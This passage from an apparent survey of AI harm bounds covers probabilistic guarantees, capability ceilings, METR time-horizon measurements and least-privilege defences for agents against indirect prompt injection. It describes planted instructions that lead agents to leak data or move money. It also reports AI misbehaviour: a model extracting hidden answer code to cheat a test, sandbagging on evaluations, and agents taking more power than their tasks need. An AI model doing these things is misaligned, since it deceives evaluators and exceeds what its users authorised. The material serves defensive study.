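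The guarantee holds because the true theory rarely loses most of its weight, since the data come from the world it describes. The chance that its weight ever falls below 2% of its starting value is at most 2%. If the four theories started with 25% each, the true one has at least a 98% chance of never dropping below 0.5%, and so of never being removed by a cut-off of 0.4%. As long as it remains, the highest chance of harm given by any remaining theory is at least as high as the true chance. The probability that this bound ever fails, for any action at any moment, is at most 2%.

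The bound requires a definition of harm as something that either happens or doesn't, and data that carry information about it. Bengio and colleagues leave collecting those data to future work. The bound doesn't require a list of hazards or a written safety rule. Because harm is a yes-or-no variable, the bound limits its likelihood but not its severity. A box of gloves sent to the wrong address and a leaked medical file could count equally.

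An experiment tested the rule in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and the game exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 possible theories with equal starting weights, so a guarantee with a 5% chance of failure needs a cut-off below about 0.00005. With cut-offs near zero, the system rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With cut-offs near 1, explosions were frequent, and the system usually underestimated how dangerous the risky actions were. Intermediate cut-offs did about as well as the simple weighted average, but the theorem offers little or no assurance at those values. With more theories, the true one usually starts with less weight, so the trade-off between safety and reward is likely to be harsher outside a toy game.

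Even a version of the system that knew the true probabilities failed often when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of explosion. A game could last 25 steps, and taking a 10% risk at every step gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A limit on the risk of each action therefore bounds the risk of a whole run only if the number of actions is also limited.

### When no theory on the list is true

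The proof assumes that the list of theories includes the true one and gives it some weight. The unsigned note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that nobody can check this assumption independently, because confirming that the list contains a correct theory would require confirming that the system understands the world well enough to predict harm. The guarantee was supposed to make that second check unnecessary. The note is a weak source, since the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rule against text written with language models, but its argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

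The note's claim that the mathematics offers no fallback is too strong. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues point out that if the true theory is missing, the weight moves to whichever theories on the list are statistically closest to it. This fallback lets the system keep learning, but it does not restore the bound on harm, because the closest theory overall may be badly wrong about rare disasters. A theory in which banks never call in loans would predict a retailer's ordinary days almost perfectly, and the system would discover the omission only when the bank demanded its $5 million.

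The circularity is a bigger problem in some settings than in others. In the exploding game, the list was complete because the researchers built the game. For an agent that can only look up catalogue numbers, engineers might come close to a complete list. A general-purpose assistant is not limited in this way, and assuming its list is complete is like assuming that a safety case has named every hazard. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Their open problems include working with partial theories, correcting for errors when a neural network estimates the probabilities, and keeping the agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

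### Losses that nobody can reverse

When a loss is irreversible, a small probability may not be enough, and the operator needs to know which safeguards reduce the loss at all. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) addresses this question, starting from the formula for expected harm described earlier (probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius). Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Its figures were chosen to illustrate how the model behaves.

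They first show that the three factors tend to rise together. An attacker who gets an agent to misbehave will also try to hide the damage and widen the agent's access. In their simulation, multiplying the three averages gives an expected loss of $838 per customer session, but the actual average is $1,775.

The operator has three kinds of control: staff review of actions, measures that make harm easier to reverse, and prevention, which makes some of the catastrophic actions impossible. The operator measures risk by expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, and accepts at most $2,500. A catastrophe is an irreversible transfer of $50,000 or more, and it happens in almost 0.6% of sessions under the worst attack considered.

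Catastrophes thus fill nearly 60% of the worst 1% of sessions. Even if every other loss were zero, the average loss over that 1% would be at least about $29,700. The simulated average is higher, about $148,000, because half the catastrophes cost more than $80,000. Review and reversal don't affect catastrophic transfers in the model, so the operator can meet the $2,500 limit only through prevention.

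By definition, reversal can't help with an irreversible loss. The result also depends on the assumption that review can't help, which fits a system where staff look at transfers after the money has left.

### Approval before the action

Suppose instead that the payment system holds every transfer of $50,000 or more until a member of staff approves it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review can stop a catastrophic action, their floor shrinks in proportion to the share of such actions it stops. If reviewers stop 90% of the bad transfers, the floor falls from $29,700 to $2,970. To bring the simulated $148,000 down to $2,500, they would have to stop about 98.3%. That is demanding but possible, so review can replace prevention if it happens early enough and catches enough bad transfers.

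Their own simulation, earlier in the paper, supports this. A reviewer blocks 90% of the harmful actions he examines, and enough review brings the chance of a catastrophe below their limit of one in 1,000 sessions. But review alone could get it no lower than about 0.066%, which is still about 660 irreversible catastrophes a year at a million sessions a year.

Requiring approval before the action is a form of prevention with a person as the barrier. The agent has permission to request the transfer but not to make it. This is still less reliable than a technical block. A reviewer's 98.3% is an average, and it may fall when requests pile up, when approving becomes a habit, or when an attacker learns what an innocent request looks like. A rule that releases the money if nobody answers within an hour would undo the protection.

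The floor is also proportional to the size of the catastrophe. If the refund agents' capped account held only $2,500 per session instead of $50,000, the operator could therefore meet its limit on payment losses without estimating how often attacks succeed. Nagaraj and Lee would probably count such a cap as prevention, because it makes larger transfers impossible. Yet they list blast-radius limits among the controls that don't help with irreversible harm shared across many agents. They are right about measures that contain damage after it starts, but a cap that the bank enforces takes effect before the money moves.

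### Monitoring agents while they run

Nagaraj and Lee extend the result to guardrails and circuit breakers that act on running agents. They conclude that, for irreversible events, the probability of eventually leaving the safe state depends only on the rate at which such events arise, not on the policy of monitoring and intervention. If such events arise at an average of 0.05 a year, for example, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 39%.

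This again depends on an assumption they call commit-exogeneity, which in effect means that nothing the monitor does changes whether or when an irreversible action goes through. In Bouke's model, a monitor can change this, because a run it stops can no longer end in escape. If a monitor has a 5% chance per step of stopping the refund agent, the total chance of the run ending doubles to 10% per step, and the chance of escape in an unlimited run falls from 2% to 1%.

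Which model fits depends on whether a warning comes before the damage. A circuit breaker that trips on a burst of small test transfers can stop the large one that follows. If the breaker instead reacts to the balance, the large transfer may be the first thing it detects. A real monitor could react to both signals, so operators would need to know how often the early signs appear. Nagaraj and Lee don't estimate this, and they regard measuring such quantities in real deployments as the main unsolved problem.

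### When all the agents run on one model

Suppose a retailer runs 1,000 agents, and each agent's own errors cost $100 a month on average. If those errors are independent, they largely average out, and the loss per agent stays close to $100 even in bad months. Now suppose the model that the agents share also has a 0.5% chance each month of a fault that costs $10,000 per agent. The average loss rises only to $150 per agent a month. But half of the worst 1% of months contain the fault, so the average loss in those months is about $5,100 per agent. Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding agents doesn't reduce this figure, which they call a floor, because it comes from the shared model.

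The $600,000 ceiling on the refund agents' losses already allows for a shared fault, because it multiplies by the number of agents as if they all failed at once. The result matters for operators who estimate losses by assuming that agents fail independently. A cap on each agent's loss also lowers the floor. If a cap held each agent's loss from the fault to $1,000, the average for the worst months would fall to about $600.

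Nagaraj and Lee find two interchangeable ways to reduce the shared part of the risk of irreversible harm. Taking half the agents off the faulty model reduces it as much as preventing half of the catastrophic actions, assuming the replacement model has no shared fault of its own. Using different models, even one per agent, may also fail if agents copy one another more when conditions are bad, because their losses then move together.

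A compromised agent can also compromise others, which enlarges the exposed population. Suppose each agent in a randomly connected fleet has links to four others on average. If a compromise crosses each link with a 20% chance, each compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak stays small. At 50%, each infects two on average, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet. If the fleet is divided into four isolated groups of equal size, an outbreak that starts in one group can reach only about 20% of the fleet, but an attacker who gets into all four groups can still reach about 80%.

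## What capability tests show about limits on a model's abilities

A capability limit changes the model itself, whereas spending caps and isolating groups of agents leave its abilities unchanged. If a model cannot do something, it cannot cause any harm that requires doing it, including harms nobody has thought of. For example, a model that can't write working software can't write a computer virus or insert a flaw into a bank's code.

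Safety researchers use the term "inability argument" for the argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe because it lacks the ability. In a post sketching safety cases for more advanced systems, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that this was probably the cleanest argument that the models of the time would not cause one.

### What inability bounds

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent replaces its model with a small one that can only match written descriptions to catalogue numbers. The likelihood that this model plans a fraud, or causes any other harm that requires planning, is zero. The worst it can do is whatever follows from a wrong catalogue number. This limit on its abilities therefore bounds both likelihood and severity, because it makes the most severe events impossible. Unlike a restriction on permissions, it still holds if a thief copies the model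 and connects it to other tools, unless the thief can also teach it to plan.

A limit on a model's abilities doesn't bound exposed population, duration or reversibility, and it gives no protection against harms that require very little ability. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a model to read doses from prescriptions, and the model misplaces a decimal point once in 10,000 readings. Over five million prescriptions a year, 500 patients would get the wrong dose. Almost any useful model can read digits, so no practical limit on ability would rule out this harm. A weaker model would probably misread more often, so lowering a model's ability can make this kind of harm more likely.

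A person can also supply what the model lacks. A trained chemist who is missing one step needs much less help from a model than a beginner does, so showing that the model couldn't do the whole job alone doesn't rule out that the two could cause harm together.

### General ceilings and the removal of particular skills

A general ceiling keeps a model's overall ability below some level. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an example draft of such a policy from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The draft is for developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. A developer who adopts it chooses benchmarks in question answering, mathematics and programming and sets a maximum score for each, conservatively below the best results of early 2024. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that period, scored 91% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, so a developer might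 set the maximum there at 80%. If the model exceeds any maximum, the developer must start much heavier testing.

METR's draft sets a general ceiling on benchmark scores, which can be applied without working out what harm a model scoring 95% might do. It also sets separate maximum scores for biology, hacking and AI research, and excludes models specially trained on chemical or biological data, which could do poorly on general questions and still be dangerous in their own field. A developer may also argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability because the model is generally weaker than another one already tested for that ability. In that case, the general ceiling depends on an earlier test for a specific hazard. METR concedes in the draft that simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky abilities.

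Developers can instead try to remove one dangerous skill and keep the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two main ways of doing this. In data filtering, developers delete documents on topics such as weapons production before training. In unlearning, they train a finished model further to overwrite particular knowledge. Both methods require somebody to list the dangerous skills, and neither addresses a skill left off the list.

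The Forum reports serious limits to filtering and unlearning, even for the listed skills. Much of the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps doctors and security engineers, so thorough filtering would ruin the model for them. A model may piece together a dangerous method from harmless material, such as general chemistry and unrelated optimisation techniques. A small set of training examples may be enough to reverse unlearning. A user can also supply missing knowledge by pasting it into the conversation. A general ceiling on ability should resist pasting better, since a model that can't follow a long procedure gains little from being given one.

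The Forum also discusses distillation, in which developers use a large model to train another that is good in only one field, such as medical diagnosis. This is closer to a general ceiling than filtering is, because the developers list what the model should be able to do instead of what it shouldn't. It is unclear whether the model would continue to lack the other abilities, and a company would need a separate model for each use. For now, according to the Forum, developers rely more on measures they apply after release, including control over who may use a capable model.

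General ceilings have a different drawback because they make a model worse at everything. A developer can accept this for a model that sorts invoices, but a company that sells the most capable model available can't, and people most want a ceiling on models like these.

### Lower and upper estimates of ability

A model that solves 40 of 100 test problems might have solved 70 with clearer instructions, more time or a calculator. Its score is therefore a lower bound on its ability. An argument that a model lacks an ability needs an upper bound, a level the model won't exceed whatever people do with it.

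Added software alone can greatly change a model's test score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a player has to work out by trying things. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the neutral software that the benchmark's organisers use for all models, and 99.9% with software adapted to the model. The lower score therefore greatly understated what the model could do.

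METR's draft sets two conditions for a test to count as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The task must be a prerequisite for that ability, so that a model that fails the task very likely lacks the ability. It must also be "robustly not doable", meaning that the model still fails after a serious effort to make it succeed. Testers should make the same effort that a malicious actor with full access to the model might make, by training the model further on the task, trying the best available instructions, connecting useful tools and letting several copies work together.

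Anthropic's post also recommends reading the records of failed attempts, because a model that refused a task hasn't shown that it can't do it. It recommends running the test on models of several sizes too. If scores rise steadily with size and then suddenly drop, the largest model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. If developers can't rule out that a model is capable of sandbagging, they can't trust its test results as evidence that it lacks other abilities.

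The number of attempts matters as well. If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the usual 95% standard. An attacker who can try 100 times would then almost certainly succeed:

| Failures in a row, no successes | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | nearly 100% |
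| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker uses the model exactly as the testers did. An attacker with better tools would do better than the table suggests.

An upper estimate also goes out of date. Under METR's draft, developers repeat the full tests whenever they train a new model with at least four times the effective computing power of the last one tested. They also repeat them every six months, because people find ways to improve a model after training.

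### Time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

A model with a 12-hour time horizon will also complete some 20-hour tasks, so the horizon is not an upper limit on what the model can do. An inability argument would need to identify the task length at which the model practically never succeeds. To find that length, METR would need many tasks well beyond the model's reach, and it has been running out of them.

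Capability tests can fail to show a model's upper limit, as Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR estimated that GPT-4 in 2023 could complete tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. But its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few remained that could show its limit. METR (2026) had just enlarged the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 were meant to take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The change of tasks alone raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

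METR says on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set. A result near the top of the range can therefore show that a model handles tasks of at least roughly that length, but it can't show the upper limit of the model's abilities.

Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Counting them as failures makes sense for measuring programming skill, but it works poorly for measuring the limits of a model that might attack something, because finding a hidden file is useful to an attacker.

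METR extended the scale in November 2026 with a new set of much longer tasks, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but at that pace horizons would triple in the six months between the tests that METR's draft requires, and grow tenfold in a year.

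### Whether the benchmarks overstate ability

Some critics think these horizons are much too long. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score all of them and none involves dealing with other agents. Naam compares the benchmark with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and finds much shorter horizons there.

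OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. METR's new task set includes tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

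This is a strong objection to forecasts of how much work AI will take over, but it matters much less for an inability argument. If a benchmark overstates ability, a ceiling based on it will be too high, so the error is on the cautious side. A success rate of 35% is also far from inability, and OpenAI's estimate for the same kind of task was 13% in March. Models do best on tasks where success is easy to check, and many harmful tasks are like this. For example, an attacker knows whether he has obtained the file he wanted.

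OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. This unevenness poses a different problem for ceilings on general ability, which work best if abilities rise roughly together. If they don't, a model can stay below the ceiling on average and still be very good at one dangerous thing.

### A simulated attack on a company network

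The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the model, saved after further training, did so in 6 of 10.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six successes with a rate of 26% to 88%, so luck may explain part of the improvement. But the first complete run was enough to show that the model could carry out an attack of this length. The later checkpoint's result also shows why a test applies only to the version tested. If the institute had found a limit in the first version, the company would still have had to test the second.

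The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-guarded company. To make an inability argument, however, a developer would have to show that the model fails against real defences, which an easier range can't show once the model has completed it.

### A threshold for research speed

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's own threshold for AI research is the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, and it gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim.

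METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. It attributed about 80% of the increase to help from AI, which would put AI's contribution slightly below the line. But METR thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could be on either side of the line.

Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but a developer whose safety case rests on this ceiling would be asking regulators to accept evidence they can't see.

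### Novices in a biology laboratory

Tests of a model on its own do not measure what a person can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the summer of 2025 by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models or with the internet alone. Together, the tasks modelled reverse genetics, in which scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence.

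The main outcome was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2% did (about four people), compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the group with only the internet. With numbers this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to 6 in favour of the group with models.

After the trial, the researchers also pooled the results of the separate tasks. They estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could plausibly have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than doubled their chance. The pooled analysis deserves less weight because it wasn't the main one, but it is a good reason not to read the main result as proof that the models didn't help.

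The trial is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could take most beginners through the whole sequence, since about 95% of those who had them didn't finish. It doesn't give an upper estimate of how much those models could help, because the participants were beginners at laboratory work, and a user who knew which questions to ask might have got more out of the same models. Developers had also released more capable models by the time the results appeared in 2026.

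## Experiments on AI agents with restricted permissions

A developer who can't show what a model is unable to do can still decide which tools it gets, the approach Stix and colleagues prefer. Researchers can test such a restriction fairly directly by giving an agent simulated work, planting hostile instructions in the material it reads, and counting how often it acts on them with and without the restriction.

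### Least privilege for a job that keeps changing

Saltzer and Schroeder listed least privilege as a design principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle is easiest to apply to a program that always does the same job. A payroll program needs the salary records every month and never needs the customer database, so an administrator can set its permissions once.

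The permissions an AI agent needs change with each request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store their code. One common type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools there. A token limited to those two tools would suit this request, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires changing code.

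Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) want an agent's permissions to follow its current task and to widen only with explicit authorisation. Their report on managing agents accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. Agencies in Singapore and China recommend least privilege for agents, but according to the report it is not yet an enforceable regulation.

An operator can restrict an agent's permissions at five levels: the tools it can see, the calls it may make, the arguments it may put in those calls (such as an amount or a recipient), the data it can reach, and the permissions its sub-agents inherit. Many agents have limits only on tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits several frameworks, the software kits from which developers build agents. These frameworks let a developer choose an agent's tools, but by default they don't check whether each call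 is authorised. An agent that needs a payment tool could then pay anyone, and an outsider with no right to make a payment could get the agent to make it. Security engineers call this kind of failure a confused deputy.

The usual way to restrict sub-agents is to set one limit on permissions for the whole task. The system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets this limit before the agent reads any outside text, so a hostile document can't influence it. Sub-agents get permissions only within that limit.

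### One order under two sets of permissions

Suppose a researcher asks the purchasing agent for ten boxes of gloves from the laboratory's usual supplier, for no more than €200. The company could give the agent either of these sets of permissions:

| Level | Wide set | Narrow set |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Catalogue, orders, email, supplier database | Catalogue, orders |
| Calls | Place, change or cancel any number of orders | Place one order |
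| Arguments | Any item and delivery address, up to the card's €2,000 a day | Gloves, at most 10 boxes and €200, delivered to the laboratory |
| Data | All prices, past orders and correspondence | This supplier's glove prices |
| Sub-agents | Everything the parent can do | Looking up prices |

An agent with the wide set of permissions could send a competitor the company's negotiated prices, replace a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, cancel a colleague's urgent order, or spend €2,000 on unneeded reagents. An agent with the narrow set can order the wrong size of glove or gloves the laboratory doesn't need, and lose at most €200.

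The narrow set of permissions makes the leak, the altered bank details and the cancelled order impossible, whether a fraudster, a misreading or a software fault would have caused them. It also bounds the severity of a bad glove order. It doesn't make a bad order less likely, and whether the company can undo one still depends on the supplier's returns policy.

Narrow permissions also make the agent less useful. If the supplier has run out and offers a slightly more expensive brand for €210, the agent with narrow permissions has to stop and ask, while the one with wide permissions would buy it. A limit on each request also doesn't limit the number of requests. If a fraudster could submit 100 glove requests in the researcher's name, the agent could waste up to €20,000, unless the company also kept the daily limit on the card. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in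 *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and identified bounding such accumulated effects as one of the main unsolved problems.

It isn't always clear which set of permissions is the narrowest. To find out when a parcel will arrive, an agent could read either one email thread or one row of the orders table, and neither permission contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes how MiniScope, a system that picks minimal permissions, compares them by whether one contains another and, where that leaves a choice, picks the set with the lowest cost. Somebody has to assign those costs, which means judging whether a leaked email would be worse than a leaked order, so the choice still requires some thinking about particular harms.

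### Three properties in one session

Under a popular rule of thumb, an agent session should have at most two of these three properties: it reads text that outsiders could have written, it can reach confidential data or powerful tools, and it can send information out or alter other systems. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, credits the programmer Simon Willison with popularising the idea and Meta with formalising it as the "Agents Rule of Two".

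The purchasing agent can easily break this rule because it reads invoices from outsiders, has access to the company's negotiated prices, and can send email. An invoice with hidden instructions could get it to email the prices to the invoice's author. Removing any one of these properties blocks this theft. The company could have the agent read only forms that its own staff fill in, keep the price agreements out of its reach, or have it draft messages for a person to send.

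The rule applies to a whole session because an agent that loses a permission still remembers what it learned with it. An agent could read the price agreements, lose access to them, and then receive permission to send email, without having both permissions at once. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that a session keep each property until the system discards the agent's memory of it, and that sub-agents inherit the properties.

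Parkinson and colleagues also propose raising the price of permissions as a session approaches the forbidden combination of three properties. The price multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − share of the three properties already held), which is 1.5 for a session with one property and 3 for a session with two. The system would refuse the third outright. The agent would pay from a limited budget, so it would have a reason to choose a less powerful tool when one will do, provided its developers have set it up to conserve the budget. Parkinson and colleagues haven't run experiments on this proposal.

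The rule is only partly generic. It protects against outsiders who hijack an agent to steal or damage something, whatever their method, but it doesn't prevent mistakes such as the purchasing agent misreading "10 boxes of 100", which can happen without any untrusted text. An outsider could also cause harm through an agent with only two of the properties, for example by getting an agent with no access to secrets to place hundreds of useless orders. Podala Narasimha writes that serious harm "typically" requires all three, but reports no measurements.

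### Tests with planted instructions

Much of the experimental work uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. An agent carries out everyday tasks with simulated tools, such as banking tools, while some of the data it retrieves contains an attacker's instructions (indirect prompt injection). Researchers measure how often the agent does what the attacker wanted and how often it still completes the user's task.

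*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and the arguments the agent may use with it, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's own Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read more emails and post messages. Once it has found the account's name, the rules can narrow to allow messages only to that account. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent would need permission to send email, which the task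 never required.

Because the language model that writes Progent's rules might be tricked, a separate program uses logic to check whether the proposed rules would allow any call that the current ones block. A change that would expand the agent's permissions in this way needs explicit approval, which the operator can leave to a person or refuse in every case. Other changes take effect automatically.

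On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents stayed about as useful on both benchmarks, and that only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

These reductions are large, but 1.0% is not an upper bound on the attack success rate. Even at that rate, 10,000 hostile emails would lead to about 100 successful attacks. The guarantee covers only the growth of permissions, so an attack can still succeed through a call that the rules already allow or that somebody approves by mistake. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent checks only tool calls. If planted text persuades the agent to tell its user that a fraudulent supplier is reliable, the agent makes no call that Progent could block.

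*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that controls how information moves between agents, tools and databases. SEAgent labels each of these and records which ones have passed information to which. Its rules can then forbid a whole path, such as from a stranger's message to a door lock, even if every step would be acceptable alone. No attack succeeded in the paper's benchmarks, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection.

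IsolateGPT, an earlier design that gives each tool its own compartment run by a separate language model, was much more restrictive in practice. In tests by Ji and colleagues, it reduced task success by up to 34% and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases on tasks that needed several tools. It also remained vulnerable to an attack through documents planted in its database. CaMeL, which Ji and colleagues also discuss, likewise uses isolation to control access to information, while AgenTRIM filters an agent's tools at each step.

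SEAgent's perfect score also depends on the assumption that agents exceed their permissions only when an outsider prompts them to. The test doesn't cover agents that take shortcuts on their own, and this gap matters a great deal for unnamed hazards.

Agents sometimes take more power than they need when nobody has asked them to. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people add to agents for a particular kind of job, and identified 6,590 (nearly 10%) that could do more than the user's task called for. Restricting the skills reduced excessive actions in its tests by 89%, and they still did their legitimate work.

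### Hiding dangerous tools until somebody authorises them

Progent lets an agent attempt a forbidden call and then blocks it. Risk-Aware Causal Gating, the system in Iyer and Suresh Babu's *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), hides the tool from the agent instead. Every tool comes with a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. Tools that only read are low-risk, tools that make reversible changes are medium-risk, and tools that delete things, send them outside or move money are high-risk.

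At each step, the system works out a route to the user's goal and shows the agent only the next tool on that route. If the tool is risky, the system hides it until a trusted step has established a required fact, such as the user's confirmation of a payment. If the fact is missing, the system shows the agent a tool that can establish it. If no such tool exists, the agent has to ask for help.

The system chooses among routes by adding the number of steps to a penalty for risk:

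cost of a route = number of steps + λ × risk points

A medium-risk tool has 1 risk point and a high-risk tool has 4. The system picks the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the risk points. The operator chooses λ, and a higher value favours longer routes with less risk. Suppose the agent could reach its goal in one step with a high-risk tool or in four steps with low-risk ones. If λ is 0.5, the risky route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe one scores 4, so the system picks the risky route. It then withholds the high-risk tool because nobody has authorised it, and the task fails. If λ is 2, the risky route scores 9, so the system picks the safe one.

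The test had 182 tasks involving calendars, email and files, and about 100 simulated tools. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked useful but the agent wasn't yet authorised to use it. Iyer and Suresh Babu attacked each of these 80 tasks with planted instructions in three different wordings, which made 240 attacks. The agent in the main test was a simple program that always obeyed a planted instruction if it could see the necessary tool. They compared several ways of choosing which tools the agent sees:

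| Tools the agent sees | Medium- and high-risk tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten that best match the request's wording | 2.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Those it could use at that moment | 1.5 | 75% | 100% |
| Next one on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Next one on the route, if authorised (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |
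| The same with λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |

Showing the agent fewer tools isn't enough by itself to stop attacks. When shown only the ten best-matching tools, the agent saw about a tenth as many risky tools as with the full set, but every attack still worked because those ten included the tool the attacker wanted.

When λ was set badly, at 0.5, the agent failed 20 of the 182 tasks, which was half of the tasks that needed an authorised action. With λ at 2, the system never withheld a tool the agent legitimately needed for such a task.

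Iyer and Suresh Babu then replaced the simple program with seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. For every model, the rate of dangerous calls under attack was 25% with the shortest-route filter and 0% with the authorisation check. All seven completed every task that needed an authorised action, though the extra steps used about 17% more text on average.

The seven models, though very different, all had a rate of exactly 25% because of how the test was designed. In 20 of the 80 tasks, the shortest route used a dangerous tool that nobody had authorised. The figure therefore reflects the tasks Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote, and it doesn't estimate how often attacks would succeed in a real office. They acknowledge this, and also that they haven't tried the system on a benchmark written by others, such as AgentDojo.

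The result also depends on what can establish the authorising fact. When the planted text could establish that fact, for example by marking a recipient as confirmed, the attack success rate rose from 0% back to 25%.

### What the tests show about unnamed hazards

All these benchmarks use known attacks on simulated tasks, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of protection against attacks that haven't been invented yet or faults that involve no attacker.

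The zero from Iyer and Suresh Babu is a different kind of evidence from Progent's 1.0%. If a model had seen the dangerous tool and declined to use it in all 240 attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, and a cleverer attack might do better. In the main test, however, the agent failed to make the call only because the tool wasn't there. When a tool is hidden, the wording of the attack, the model's judgement and its reason for wanting the tool make no difference. The case for protection against unnamed hazards therefore rests on the tool's absence, and the experiment mainly checks that the software works as designed.

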